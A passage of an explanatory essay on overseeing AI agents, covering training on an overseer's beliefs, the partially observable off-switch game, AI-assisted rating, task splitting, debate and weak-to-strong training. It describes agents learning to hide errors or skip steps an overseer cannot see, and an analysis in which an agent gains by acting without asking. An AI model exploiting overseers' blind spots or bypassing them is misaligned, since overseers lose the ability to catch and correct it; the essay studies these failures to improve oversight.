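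A developer who knew what the overseer believes could build those beliefs into the training. The algorithm would then look for true values that explain the overseer's choices, given what she could see. This adjustment led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary training found it in none. The adjustment worked in an example where an agent had to install a package that shows no message when installation succeeds. With ordinary training, an overseer who took silence as a sign of success taught the agent to skip the installation, and one who distrusted silence taught it to print long logs that she didn't want.

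The adjustment failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the overseer's choices can reveal only the average value of those two runs. A reward function could give a very high value to success with errors hidden and still explain every choice she makes. No amount of further comparison would expose the mistake. (The researchers think one of the three successes was luck, because their theory predicted the same kind of ambiguity there.)

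Modelling the rater's view therefore helps when her choices and beliefs together determine the value of every run. In that case, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But somebody still has to find out what she believes. Beliefs vary from person to person, and people don't hold a probability for every possible run. For the clerk, it would be simpler to compare the agent's summary with a bank statement, so that she can't mistake a rejected payment for one the agent never tried.

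### Asking someone who knows less

The case for an agent asking permission is also weaker when its overseer sees only part of the situation. In the basic off-switch game, an agent with the right goal never does worse by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that deferring can lead to a worse outcome when the agent knows something the person doesn't.

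In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works properly on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

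If the agent always asks first, she refuses when she has version 1.0, because running unknown code is then worth −1 to her on average, and agrees when she has version 2.0, because it is then worth 2. Her average payoff over all four cases is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The increase comes from running the older code when she has version 1.0, which is worth 3 to her but which she would have refused because she couldn't tell that it was safe.

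In this game, the agent does best by sometimes bypassing the overseer, even though she never makes a mistake and they have exactly the same goal. The agent could always defer to her without loss if she had all of its information. An agent with all of her information would never need to defer.

Between those extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that this happens in some games, and that the agent can also defer less when it knows less itself. Letting the two exchange a limited message can have the same effect, because a new plan, in which the agent sometimes acts alone, can become worthwhile. More information or communication never worsens the overseer's expected result, but a designer who wants the off switch to stay in use can't assume that a slightly better report will help.

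A complete report does help, because if the agent tells her which code it has, she can approve the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. The clerk's agent could do the same by putting everything it knows about a payment into its request, if she can understand it. The result covers a single decision in which asking carries no penalty and the goal is shared. An agent with a wrong goal would have worse reasons to avoid her, and she might not be able to tell from its behavior which kind of reason it had.

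### Using AI to help the overseer judge

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work alone could ask another AI system to point out flaws in it or do part of the rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls this rater assistance. The paper also notes that people find it harder to add anything when the AI alone already judges better than they do.

A good critique would supply the step that most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed. An assistant could write, "A £50 charge with a £50 refund leaves a balance of £50", and the clerk would see the fault at once. Participants readily dealt with the visible defects, which a comment explained, although they also had to make the checks pass before moving on. The clerk would still have to judge whether a reported flaw is real, and an assistant's failure to find one wouldn't prove that the work is sound.

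*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two other kinds of help. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They chose tests on which both people and AI make mistakes. The most common answer among three people without help was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78% of the time.

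In the first kind of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage people from choosing the one with the highest confidence. In the second kind, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

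| | Without help | With three suggested answers | With the question divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but people corrected far fewer of its errors. Out of every 100 questions, they corrected about 13 of Sonnet's mistakes without help and 7 with its suggestions. The suggestions improved their results on questions Sonnet had got right, which is of little use to an overseer who has to catch its mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans, people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with the question divided.

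People often missed the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's suggestions. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, people choosing from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been too convincing, much as the lists of requirements made people surer without making them noticeably more accurate.

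The comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. Because each kind of help also came from a different AI model, we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a test about bias and fairness, but suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a test of facts, where the assistant couldn't search the web.

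### What splitting the task leaves to her

If a tax question is divided into where the supplier is registered, what it sold and when, the clerk can look up each part. She then has to judge each answer and whether the three together settle the question. If the agent leaves out an exemption, the conclusion can be wrong even when all three answers are right.

In practice, people may have little left to judge. On one test of cultural knowledge in the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing its answers, the task they had already found difficult. If the system instead had the clerk look up the supplier's registration herself, without showing her its own answer, it would get more independent evidence from her, but this would take more of her time.

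A firm could also let the AI judge most cases and send the clerk only those where she is likely to do better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The models' confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated more confidence in the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%. Routing still requires someone to know which cases the clerk understands better than the AI does.

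### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Supporters of this method hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack, so that the person can judge arguments she couldn't have produced. For example, if one system tells a clerk that a foreign supplier's invoice needs no local tax, the other might reply that the supplier has a local tax registration. The clerk can check the registration without knowing the rest of the law.

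The judge must still be able to check the claim the argument depends on. The dispute over the story experiment is relevant here because it drew on earlier work in which humans judged debates. According to Chandna and colleagues, those judges lacked the full story but had several other sources of information to test the arguments against. Without any such source, a judge can only reward whichever side sounds better, and debate would train both sides to sound good.

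The two systems must also disagree on the points that matter. Shi and colleagues didn't test debate, but they found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. If both systems are wrong about the tax rule in the same way, neither may challenge it, and the clerk will hear them argue about something else. Assigning the debaters to opposite sides would at least make them look for objections, though they might not find the right one.

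### Training a strong model on weak judgements

A developer could train a more capable model on the overseer's judgements as they are and hope that it learns what she was trying to judge, without her mistakes. T-REX did something like this when it outperformed its teachers using online workers' faulty rankings, but the games were simple and several people had ranked each pair.

Whether it works depends on the pattern of the clerk's errors. Suppose she labels the tax on 100 invoices and gets 20 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the correct rule still agrees with 80 labels, and no simple rule is likely to fit the other 20, so a model that prefers simple rules would probably learn the correct one. But if the 20 are all the invoices from foreign suppliers, which she taxes as if they were local, then "treat every supplier as local" agrees with all 100. A more capable model would learn her mistake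 more exactly, just as the agent in the software example learned which errors its overseer couldn't see.

More labels from her wouldn't reveal the difference, and neither would asking three colleagues who learned the job from her. She could pay a tax accountant to label 30 of the invoices, chosen to include some from foreign suppliers, and compare the results. She wouldn't have to judge the tax herself, but she would have to know that she might be wrong about foreign invoices.
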